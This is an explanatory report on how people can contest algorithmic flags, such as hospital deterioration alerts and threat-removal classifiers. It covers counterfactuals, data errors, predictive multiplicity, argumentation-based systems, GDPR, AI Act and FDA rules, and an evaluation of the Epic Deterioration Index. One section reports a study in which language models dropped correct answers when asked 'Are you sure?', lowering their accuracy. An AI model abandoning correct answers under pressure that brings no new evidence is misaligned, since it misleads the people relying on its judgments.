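A strange explanation can still be useful for starting a review. Huang and Grote distinguish a triggering standard, which requires enough evidence to justify a second look, from an overturn standard, which requires enough to reverse the decision. They adopt the triggering standard and ask for "a serious possibility of error". Freiesleben and colleagues are mainly concerned with reversal, and warn that most models make errors somewhere, so an error near the case in question is weak evidence. Whether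 such an error should trigger a review depends on how much work the check takes. The error easily justifies a one-minute recount of a patient's breathing, but probably not a week's investigation.

### Finding the right counterfactual

Huang and Grote are more optimistic than Freiesleben and colleagues about one use of counterfactuals. They argue that if a person would have received a different decision had only her race been different, she has grounds to demand a review without showing that the prediction was inaccurate. Her complaint is that the operator used a fact it had no right to use, so their argument is consistent with the proofs about nearby errors.

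Such a counterfactual is hard to find. A model might reject a candidate who would have succeeded as a white man, even though changing only race or only sex would have made no difference. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing every combination of changes, of which there are seven for three yes-or-no characteristics and 1,023 for ten. An operator that chooses which counterfactual to show can also pick one that doesn't reveal discrimination.

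In another of their examples, a medical model flags a vegan named Yaojun as at high risk of chronic fatigue and predicts that he would not be if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, which makes the prediction seem sensible, but this reason doesn't apply to Yaojun because he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron.

Yaojun learned from the counterfactual which part of his medical history mattered. This didn't show that the flag was wrong, because the same statement would be true of a vegan who really was short of iron. To see the problem, he also needed to know about thalassaemia, iron and fatigue, which is a lot to expect of a patient.

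Huang and Grote propose that people should be able to test several counterfactuals of their own, with help from a case worker who understands the model and the subject. The number of tests would have to be limited, since someone who can query a model freely may be able to reconstruct it or infer private information. They admit that case workers would be expensive. On a ward, the nurse could often do this job.

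### Wrong data

In the invented hospital, correcting the recorded breathing rate from 28 to 18 lowers the score from 6 to 3, so the alert no longer has a basis.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that correcting a wrong input makes the decision epistemically contestable if two conditions hold: the person can prove the true value, and the model gives the right decision when it receives that value. An operator could reject the second condition only by admitting that its model is unreliable. Wrong data is therefore the most straightforward ground for reversal, because the two sides don't have to agree on anything new about medicine or threats.

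An error in the data defeats a flag only if correcting it changes the result. If the patient is actually 69, the score falls from 6 to 5, but the alert stands. If the true rate was 26, the score doesn't change. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend letting people see their data and run the model on corrected values, because people can calculate only the simplest scores themselves. Huang and Grote agree that counterfactuals are a poor way to find such errors. In their example, a bank rejects a mortgage application because it has the wrong figure for the applicant's debts, and she would find the error much more easily if the bank showed her the figure.

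It can be hard to prove what the true value was at the time of an alert, because the patient's condition may have changed since. A nurse who counts 18 breaths a minute now hasn't shown that the patient was breathing at that rate an hour ago. If the patient has since improved, the original alert was correct and the new count is a reason to stop responding to it. The hospital should cancel the response either way, but it should record a data error only if the old reading was wrong.

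A more accurate input can also make a learned model less accurate. If the developers fitted the model to nurses' estimates, which in Nottingham were lower on average than a sensor's, then giving it sensor readings could make patients seem sicker than they are. The second condition would then fail, even though each reading was right.

### Models that disagree

Training a model involves choices with no single right answer, such as how complex to make it and which random numbers to start from. Different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but give different predictions for the same person. This is called predictive multiplicity.

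Suppose a hospital trains 20 equally good models and 13 of them flag a patient. If a flag is what the patient's measurements warrant, the other seven models are wrong. If no flag is warranted, the 13 are wrong. At least seven of the 20 are therefore wrong whichever answer is correct, and a model picked at random has at least a 7/20, or 0.35, chance of being wrong about this patient. In general, the estimated lower bound is

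θ̂ = min(share of models that flag, share that do not).

The 0.35 describes what would happen if the hospital repeatedly drew a model, not the patient's chance of staying well or the probability that this flag is wrong. The hospital has already chosen a model, and the measurements either warrant the flag it raised or they don't. Estimating how likely the flag is to be wrong requires a further assumption, such as that the majority of models is usually right.

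The bound is also the same, 0.15, whether three or 17 of the 20 models flag a patient, even though the patient seems to have a much better case against the flag when only three models support it. The bound can never exceed 0.5, so it can't show by itself that a flag is more likely to be wrong than right.

With only 20 models, the estimate is rough and tends to be too low. If an unlimited sample of models would split evenly, the true bound would be 0.5, but estimates from samples of 20 would average about 0.41. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that operators draw the models at random and without looking at the person's data, since an operator that could choose the models might choose ones that agree.

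The reason models disagree about a flag also matters. All 20 models might estimate a patient's risk at between 4% and 6%, with a threshold of 5%. Their estimates are close, and the flags differ only because the patient is near the threshold. If instead 13 models estimate the risk at 30% and seven at 1%, the estimates themselves conflict, and a reviewer should get more information before relying on any of them.

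Freiesleben and colleagues count predictive multiplicity, where similarly accurate models disagree about the same case, as evidence that can be enough to reverse a flag. It seems better suited to triggering a review. If 20 such models gave different risk estimates, the operator could propose to average them and act on the result, which might leave the flag in place. That response would be reasonable if the estimates were close together but weak if they were far apart. Training 20 models that all meet the operator's standards for accuracy and fairness would also be expensive.

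### Overruling evidence

Overruling evidence is a relevant fact that the system did not use and that shows the flag is wrong. For the warning post, it could be a screenshot of the man sending the user the words she quoted. Suppose the platform removes posts with more than an 80% probability of being a threat, and the text alone gives this post a 90% probability, or odds of 9 to 1. If such a screenshot is 50 times as likely to accompany a genuine warning as a threat, the odds become 9 to 50, and the probability falls to about 15%.

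The user could also point to "Careful" and "Block him", but the classifier already had those words. She would be claiming that it misinterpreted them, which is not one of Freiesleben and colleagues' three grounds. Their framework suits predictions about loans or illness, where nobody can yet see the answer. A moderator, however, can often tell whether a post is a threat by reading it, so a good argument about what the text means can be enough to reverse a removal without any new facts.

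On the ward, the fast breathing might be real but harmless. If the 74-year-old had just come back from a walk with a physiotherapist, the recorded rate of 28 would be correct and the score would still be 6, but the nurse would have good reason to wait ten minutes and count again. Overruling evidence can also show that a flag is missing. For example, a patient with a score of 3 who has suddenly become confused may need a doctor immediately.

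Freiesleben and colleagues defend this ground with the principle of total evidence, which requires people to use all the evidence they have. They also offer a proof that ideal predictions from more evidence never lead to more wrong decisions on average. If every error counts equally, this holds only when the threshold for a flag is 50%. Suppose 1,000 patients each seem to have a 4% risk and the threshold is 5%. The hospital flags nobody and misses 40 patients. New evidence then shows that 500 of them have an 8% risk and the rest have none. The hospital now flags those 500, of whom 460 are fine, so it makes 460 errors instead of 40.

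The principle still holds if the hospital weighs its errors by how bad they are. With a threshold of 5%, a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The 40 misses were therefore as bad as 760 false alarms, and the new evidence has replaced those misses with 460 false alarms.

A bigger problem in practice is that the proof concerns evidence the operator has for everyone, whereas people contesting a flag choose what to submit. Someone who did send a threat could forge a screenshot or leave out the message that shows what he meant. The operator also has no model to calculate how much an arbitrary new fact should change the probability. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that the flagged person has to argue that her evidence is important, and that the result is often a negotiation.

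### Challenges to the rule, the threshold or the objective

All three grounds accept the operator's aims. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out challenges to those aims, although they agree that people can make them.

A user might accept that her post breaks a rule against "threats of violence" but argue that the rule should have an exception for quotations, or that the platform should require more certainty before it removes anything. Neither argument depends on an error in her data or in the model's estimate. If she wins either one, the platform has to change its policy for all users.

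An operator can also choose the wrong objective. Huang and Grote cite research by Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) in which health costs were a poor substitute for health needs. Ploug and Holm report from the same research that correcting the algorithm's racial bias would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. A patient who lost out would probably have found no mistake in her own data, and other models trained to predict costs might all have given her similar scores. She could have submitted evidence that she was seriously ill, but a decision in her favour would not have fixed the fault for other patients.

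Individual contests are therefore a poor way to find this kind of fault. Usually only someone with data on many patients, such as a researcher or an auditor, can show it.

### When a person reviews the flag

Huang and Grote assume for simplicity that software makes the whole decision. They note that a person who decides with the software's help may misuse a good prediction or make up for a bad one. Freiesleben and colleagues also leave out the reviewer, since they define the actual decision only by whether the estimate exceeds the threshold.

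Their framework still fits the flag itself, because the software raises it automatically, but it doesn't settle whether the reviewer acted rightly. Suppose the nurse finds that the recorded breathing rate was wrong but calls a doctor anyway because the patient looks grey and is sweating. The correction defeats the flag but not her decision, which rests on better evidence than the flag did. A patient's family might also want to contest a nurse's decision to override a correct alert if the patient then deteriorated.

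The theory fits automatic removal on a platform almost perfectly. Once a moderator has confirmed a removal, the user must also contest the moderator's reading of the post. If the moderator accepted the flag in two seconds without reading to the end, the software effectively made the decision, but the user has no way to know. Ploug and Holm's fourth category, the division of labour, is especially useful here because it would require the operator to disclose what the software and the moderator each did.

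The theory also depends on whether the two sides want the same thing. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that they do, since a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Huang and Grote treat the relationship as adversarial because an operator may prefer to hide its mistakes. With hospital alerts, the two sides usually want the same thing. Nurses and patients both benefit from an accurate breathing rate, and a contest may be just a conversation at the bedside. Moderation is closer to adversarial, since people who post real threats also want their posts back, and a platform saves money when fewer people appeal.

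### Attacking a premise and recalculating

Some researchers have built systems that let a person contest a decision by changing the argument for it. The system starts with a conclusion, such as "remove this post", and connects it to arguments that support or attack it. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1 for how strong it is on its own, and a formula combines the scores.

One such formula combines the supporters' strengths, v₁ to vₙ, into a single number s = 1 − (1 − v₁) × … × (1 − vₙ), and combines the attackers' strengths into a number a in the same way. If s is larger than a, the conclusion's score rises from its base score b to b + (1 − b)(s − a). If a is larger, the score falls to b − b(a − s).

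For the warning post, suppose the conclusion starts at 0.5. The argument "the user is threatening someone" supports it with a strength of 0.8, and "the post tells readers to be careful" attacks it with a strength of 0.3. The conclusion rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the platform removes the post. The user then adds the argument that she is quoting a message she received, which attacks the premise that she is threatening someone. If the new argument has a strength of 0.9, the premise falls from 0.8 to 0.08. The conclusion falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.39, and the platform restores the post.

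*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents a system of this kind called ArgEval. A language model turns policy documents, such as clinical guidelines, into general arguments for and against each option and records the conditions under which each argument applies. For a new patient, the model extracts the relevant facts, and the software drops the arguments that don't apply and uses the formula to score each option.

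Because many cases share the same arguments, a correction to one case can change later ones. Dejl and colleagues call this global contestability, as opposed to local contestability, in which a correction affects only the case in dispute.

The researchers tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model wrote descriptions of 360 imaginary patients, and rules reviewed by an oncologist determined which of nine treatments were suitable for each patient. For one elderly patient, ArgEval gave high scores to two unsuitable treatments, surgery and a strong course of radiotherapy. The researchers slightly changed the strengths of the arguments about radiotherapy. They also clarified the descriptions of two facts about surgery, because the model had not treated a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, as ruling out an operation.

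These corrections raised the share of ArgEval's scores that matched the correct label from 80.1% to 87.8% across all patients, the same share as the plain language model.

This promising result shows that one contest can correct a repeated mistake, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers made the corrections themselves and already knew the right answers. The 360 patients were combinations of the same five characteristics, and a third had a tumour in the thalamus, so a correction for one patient was bound to apply to many others. Dejl and colleagues leave tests with real users to future work.

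ArgEval's explanations are faithful to the calculation, because the arguments on the screen are the ones that produce the score. But a language model chose the arguments and their initial strengths, and the calculation doesn't show why the model gave an argument 0.8 instead of 0.5. In the case study, the researchers adjusted the strengths until the radiotherapy score fell just below 0.5, the highest score that counted as "not recommended". They had good medical reasons, but the same adjustments would have lowered the score even without those reasons.

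*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of adjustment. A user chooses how strong the conclusion should be, and an algorithm changes the weights of the links between arguments until the conclusion reaches that strength. This makes sense for film recommendations, one of the paper's examples, because the user's taste is the standard. It would be a poor way to settle a dispute about a threat, since the user could start from the verdict she wanted and get weights that produce it. An operator needs evidence for each change, and more evidence if the change will affect other people. Giving more weight to claims of quotation would protect other users who post warnings, but it would also help people who disguise their threats as quotations.

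### Asking the same model again

An operator could respond to a contested flag by running the software again. This achieves nothing if the classifier always gives the same score to the same text. A language model may give a different answer the second time, but the new answer isn't necessarily more accurate.

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) gave ten language models seven kinds of classification task, then challenged each answer with a question that contained no new evidence, such as "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell for every model, by an average of 17%.

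A user who appealed to such a model might get her post back simply because she objected, and so might someone who had posted a real threat. The models are now old, and newer ones may change their answers less readily. But a model that never changed its first answer would be no more useful as a reviewer, because a review has value only if the reviewer is more likely to change a wrong answer than a correct one.

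Independence helps because two reviewers who make different mistakes can catch each other's. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of posts that quote a threat to warn others, and a moderator who hasn't seen its verdict also misjudges 10% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 1% of these posts. If they tend to misunderstand the same posts, the figure could be as high as 10%.

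Different models can still make related mistakes. The 20 models in the hospital example all learned from the same patients' records. If those records consistently understate the risk for one group, all 20 may agree and be wrong. The estimated bound would then be zero, which means only that comparing the models gave no evidence of error.

A human reviewer isn't automatically independent either. Automation bias can lead a moderator to follow the "threat" label, and a moderator who reads only the same text as the classifier can't learn who wrote the quoted words. A judge-first design would make the review more independent, especially if the operator also shows the moderator any evidence the user submitted. The moderator needs the authority to restore the post.

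## Which laws give a right to reasons, human review or contest

An operator must answer evidence against a flag only if a law or its own rules require it. Several of the strongest legal rights apply only when software makes a decision by itself. Because most flags go to a reviewer first, an operator can often argue that a person made the decision and that these rights don't apply.

### When a flag counts as a decision

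The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes simple software, so both the invented hospital's three-rule score and a learned model count.

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) that lawyers usually call SCHUFA. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked the agency what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It added that the lenders made the decisions.

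The judges held that Article 22 applied to SCHUFA because producing the score was itself a decision. The German court that referred the case had found that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases, so the score played a "determining role". The judges also reasoned that if producing the score did not count as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the refusal, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates scores.

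This conclusion relies on the German court's description of how banks use the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The judgment does not set a percentage for "almost all" or settle what happens when a reviewer agrees with the software for good reasons.

Suppose a platform's software flags 1,000 posts as threats, and 950 really are threats. One moderator reads every post and correctly confirms 950 flags and rejects 50. Another confirms all 1,000 without reading any. Both follow the flag at least 95% of the time, but only the second leaves the decision to the software. A literal reading of the SCHUFA ruling might cover both. It makes more sense to treat the flag as decisive only when a moderator adds no real judgment. A court could test that by looking at what the moderator does with the 50 wrong flags.

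Under the UK's version of the GDPR, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

SCHUFA also involved two separate organisations, the credit agency that produced the score and the bank that used it. A platform that runs its own classifier and employs its own moderators can explain both the flag and the decision to remove, so there is less risk that nobody will have the information. A hospital that buys a secret score from a vendor is more like the bank, because it may not be able to explain how the score was produced.

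The 74-year-old's alert probably falls outside Article 22 because its effect is too small. The protocol gives the nurse little choice about calling the medical team, but a doctor's visit is hardly a serious burden, and the doctor then makes a new decision about treatment. If the software fails to flag a patient and nobody comes, the harm could be far greater. But that patient would first have to show that the absence of an alert was a decision about her.

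When software removes the warning post without a moderator, the decision is clearly automated, so the dispute would be about whether losing one post affects the user significantly enough. She would have a stronger case if the software closed an account she needs for her work.

The CJEU reads Article 22 as prohibiting the decisions it covers, whether or not anyone complains. An operator can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In each case, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Even then, a hospital can base such decisions on health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

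In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an operator could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead.

### What the operator has to explain

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people subject to these automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract, according to the CJEU's press release. The refusal followed an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

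An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the firm's answer.

The CJEU focused on whether CK could understand the explanation. She was entitled to learn the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, but the operator could not refuse to explain the system on the grounds that it was complex. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

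That is a counterfactual explanation. If the rule applied to the 74-year-old's alert, the hospital could name the three inputs and say which changes to them would have prevented the alert.

The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, so a merely plausible rationale from a language model would not be enough. Dun & Bradstreet's explanation may have had a similar fault, since it did not match the refusal. The CJEU held that if the Austrian court confirmed the mismatch, the firm would have to explain how it reached the real result.

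A patient needs the recorded value to discover that a nurse miscounted, and the GDPR makes that value easier to get than an explanation. The CJEU based the right to check one's own data on the opening words of Article 15(1), which apply whether or not there was an automated decision. Article 16 also gives the patient the right to have wrong data corrected.

The 74-year-old can therefore ask for the recorded rate of 28 and dispute it, even if a nurse and a doctor made every decision. The hospital has to correct a proven error, but Article 16 does not require it to reconsider what it did because of the error.

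Trade secrets can limit these rights but do not remove them. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a business secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. An operator that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This protects legitimate secrets, but a person may have to bring a complaint to learn why the software flagged her.

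Quebec has a similar provision written for health care. Section 65 of its Act respecting health and social services information applies when a health body makes a decision based exclusively on automated processing of information it holds. The body must tell the person this no later than when it announces the decision. If she asks, it must also tell her:

- which information it used;
- the reasons for the decision and the main factors behind it;
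- that she has a right to have the information corrected.

She must also have an opportunity to present her observations to a staff member who is in a position to review the decision.

This is close to what a patient needs in order to contest a flag, and unlike Article 22, the section does not require the decision to have a significant effect. But the word "exclusively" leaves out ordinary ward alerts, because a nurse or doctor decides how to respond. A hospital might also try to avoid the duty by having an employee approve every output. A patient could cite SCHUFA to argue that approval without real review shouldn't count, but the judgment does not bind Quebec's courts.

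### Whether the GDPR already gives people evidence

The GDPR supports access to some kinds of evidence people need to contest a decision much better than others. In their legal analysis, Freiesleben and colleagues write that people "may arguably" have rights to this evidence, which is more accurate than their conclusion that EU law already grants those rights.

The GDPR clearly gives people the right to see and correct their personal data. Freiesleben and colleagues also have good reason to claim that people can submit new facts, such as the user's screenshot of the original threats, because a right to express a point of view would mean little if the operator could refuse to read what they sent. But this right depends on Article 22, so it does not help a person whose case a human reviewer has genuinely decided. The GDPR also has no rule about how strong new evidence must be before the operator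 has to change its decision.

Their case for letting people run the model on altered data is weaker. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* supports telling people how different data would have changed a result, but the operator can do that with examples it chooses itself. The CJEU did not give CK a right to test examples of her own. This matters because an operator can choose a counterfactual example that hides discrimination, as Huang and Grote point out.

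A duty to disclose predictive multiplicity has the least legal support. If a hospital has trained only one model, the predictions of 19 others it could have trained are not part of the procedure it "actually applied". Freiesleben and colleagues rely on recital 71, part of the GDPR's introductory text, which calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors. Courts use recitals to interpret the law, and the CJEU used this one in both cases. But a general duty to minimise errors is much less specific than a duty to train more models and disclose how often they disagree.

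Freiesleben and colleagues also argue that explanations such as counterfactuals cannot by themselves satisfy the right to contest. The CJEU suggested that a counterfactual might suffice, but it was addressing the right to information. Still, the judges said that the main purpose of that information is to help people contest decisions. A person who received a counterfactual and still could not tell whether the decision was wrong could use that reasoning to ask for more information.

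### What the reviewer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Its main duties concern systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the developer, must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output.

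Article 26 covers the deployer, which in these examples is the hospital. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A log could help a patient show which breathing rate the software had when it raised an alert.

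The requirement of authority matters because a nurse who knows a flag is wrong can do little about it if she has to follow it anyway. But authority to reject a wrong flag doesn't ensure that a reviewer will notice one, as Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with biased models showed.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives an affected person the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even when a human reviewer is involved, so it could help many people whom Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out. However, it covers only uses listed in Annex III of the Act.

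This limit produces odd results in medicine. The invented hospital's score is probably not an AI system under the Act, because people wrote all its rules. A learned model that predicts deterioration is high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this assessment. Articles 14 and 26 apply to these high-risk devices, but Article 86 does not, because medical devices are not an Annex III category. Software that triages emergency patients is in Annex III, so all three articles cover it. Its deployer must also tell patients that the software makes decisions about them or helps to make them.

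Content moderation is not on the list, so a classifier that removes threats is not high-risk just because it moderates posts. The user whose warning was removed would rely mainly on the GDPR and the EU's Digital Services Act.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in its Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so it would be difficult to use before December 2027. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would not apply to them directly.

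### When US law expects a clinician to check the basis

US rules on clinical decision support are concerned with what clinicians can check, and they do not give the flagged patient a right to reasons. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment.
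2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

How a hospital measures breathing can affect whether a risk score meets the first criterion. In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA generally does not treat vital signs taken at separate moments as a pattern, but it does treat continuous readings as one. A score based on a nurse's occasional breathing counts could therefore pass, while one that analyses a continuous stream from a wearable sensor would fail.

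For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which inputs the software needs, how they built and tested it, and which patients' data they used, so that a clinician can judge whether those patients resemble her own. The software should also show how its logic applies to the individual patient. In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests treatments for kidney failure shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a medical guideline. The FDA expects this information even when the software is proprietary.

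The FDA says urgent tasks fail this criterion because of automation bias. Clinicians who must act quickly have less time to consider other information, so they are more likely to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because no alert prompted them. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against certain software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems, but the requirements do apply if the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

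The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not made clear when a decision is "time-critical". A sepsis alarm clearly calls for a time-critical decision, but a list of patients for a doctor to see during the day is harder to classify.

Regulated devices need not meet the fourth criterion, so it does not guarantee that every clinician can check every flag. A nurse also cannot use it to demand an explanation from her hospital. The FDA states that its guidance "does not establish any rights for any person".

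A separate federal rule, ONC (2024), covers software for health records. It revised the decision-support standards in the certification programme that the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology runs for this software. Developers must supply detailed information about predictive tools, commonly called a model card, which the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compares to a nutrition label. The card can help a hospital judge whether a model suits its patients, but it describes the model in general, so a nurse cannot use it to find out why a particular patient was flagged.

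ONC's proposed rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, known as HTI-5, would drop the model card entirely, remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven others. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, ONC's reasons include a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The model card requirement was in force when the California office wrote in February 2026, and ONC's page still described its removal as a proposal on 26 August.

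The concern about the cards' usefulness is reasonable if clinicians rarely read them, but a hospital's purchasing staff could use them even if nurses never do. Without the cards, hospitals would depend more on what vendors choose to disclose.

The table compares the main provisions.

| Law | Who holds the right | What triggers it | What the operator or developer must disclose | Whether the outcome can change |
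|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, opening words of Article 15(1), and Article 16 | Anyone whose personal data the operator uses | A request | The person's data | The operator must correct wrong data, but Article 16 does not require a new decision |
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The person affected | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | The procedure and principles actually applied | Yes. The person can contest a permitted decision and obtain human intervention |
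| Quebec health-information law, section 65 | The person affected | A decision based exclusively on automated processing | The use of automation and, on request, the information used, reasons and main factors | Yes. The person can present observations to someone able to review the decision |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | No individual right. Providers and deployers have duties | A high-risk system | What overseers need to understand the system and its output | The overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the output |
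| AI Act, Article 86 (in practice, probably from December 2027) | The person affected | A harmful decision based on a system covered by Annex III, except one for critical infrastructure | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only |
| US device law, fourth criterion | No individual right. Developers can qualify for an exemption | Decision-support software for health professionals | The basis for a recommendation, to the clinician | The clinician can reach a different decision |
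| US health-record certification rule (removal proposed) | No right for patients. Users of certified software receive the information | A predictive tool that a developer supplies with certified software | A model card | No |

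## What hospitals need to build around an alert

None of these laws sets out what staff should do in the minutes after a ward alert, so each hospital has to decide. That decision can matter more than the choice of score. Many hospitals combine an early warning score with a rapid response team, a small group of critical care staff who come to patients on ordinary wards. Yet a Cochrane review found no consistent benefit to patients from this combination, according to *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*.

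### Eleven hospitals in New Jersey

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, had better results with the Epic Deterioration Index, the proprietary score that did worse than plain NEWS at Yale. Nahass, Hanna and colleagues published the evaluation in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. When a score reaches 60 out of 100, the start of the top band, the software sends a message directly to the rapid response team's phones.

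The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% before the hospitals introduced the system to 18.6% afterward. The share of high-risk stays in which someone activated the rapid response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

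RWJBarnabas had spent about a year preparing. Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024 that a committee had started in February 2023 by checking how often the alerts went off and whether they identified the right patients. The committee found the system oversensitive and adjusted it. It also chose to alert the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or the attending doctor, to spare ward staff extra work and avoid delays. The message gives the main reason for the alert. The group tried the system at its flagship hospital from May 2023, then at three hospitals whose teams were made up differently, and extended it to the rest in March 2024.

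Local checks of this kind are worth the time. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that a meta-analysis of Epic's tools found an average AUROC of 0.79 for the index and recommended that hospitals tailor both models and thresholds to their own patients.

The hospitals also don't message the team about patients who are already receiving intensive care or comfort care (care meant to relieve suffering, not to cure), or who have set off a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours, according to Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*.

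### Why the cause of the fall is uncertain

Pennic writes that the alerts "drove" the fall in mortality. The study can't establish that, because it compared patients before and after the change, and the alerts were not the only change. RWJBarnabas also introduced a sepsis alert and began reviewing patients' deaths, according to *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a news item from AONL, an association of nurse leaders. RWJBarnabas hospitals were still moving to Epic's record system in 2024. Mortality might also have been falling already.

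Another problem is that the score determines who counts as high risk. If trained staff start recording vital signs more often, they will catch more brief spikes, and patients who are less ill will reach 60. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 high-risk patients, of whom 231 die. More frequent recording then adds 331 milder cases, of whom 17 die. Mortality in the group falls from 23.1% to 18.6%, even though no deaths were prevented.

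Nahass and colleagues found 18% lower odds of death after adjusting for differences in risk. The unadjusted odds were about 24% lower, so the adjustment removed part of the apparent benefit. From a starting mortality of 23.1%, an 18% reduction in odds corresponds to a mortality of roughly 19.8%. That is a fall of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 4.5 before adjustment, and a relative reduction in deaths of about 14%. Adjustment can only account for differences that the records capture.

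Team activations rose by 12.2 points, so if they alone had reduced deaths by even 3.3 points, each death averted would have taken only about four more activations. That would be a surprisingly large effect, so something else probably helped. Rutgers Health reports that the researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic calls to the team. One researcher said the benefit came from "the partnership around the algorithm".

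Patients who score just below 60 are a useful comparison group because they have the same doctors and benefit from the same general improvements, but the team is not called for them. If their mortality fell as much as that of patients above 60, the calls would be an unlikely cause, whereas little change would strengthen the case for the calls. The comparison is imperfect because staff who know about the score may also watch a patient at 58 more closely.

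In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) used the threshold in this way at Stanford, with the same index. They used regression discontinuity, which tests for a jump in outcomes at the threshold and assumes that patients a point or two apart are otherwise alike. In a cohort of 9,938 patients, the intervention was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point reduction in a combined outcome of rapid response activation, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest.

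This design gives better evidence about cause, but only for patients near the threshold. Before a hospital can tell whether an alert is working, it also has to decide whether the alert should prevent rapid response activations or prompt them. At Stanford, an activation counted as a bad event that the alert should prevent, whereas in New Jersey the alert was meant to activate the team.

Neither study is a reason to prefer the Epic index to NEWS, because a NEWS alert sent to the same staff might have done as well or better. At Yale, Edelson and colleagues found that the Epic index gave a median warning of one hour at its high-risk threshold, compared with eight hours for NEWS and 11 for eCART. A team that took an hour to arrive would use up the whole of that one-hour warning.

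### How other hospitals deliver alerts

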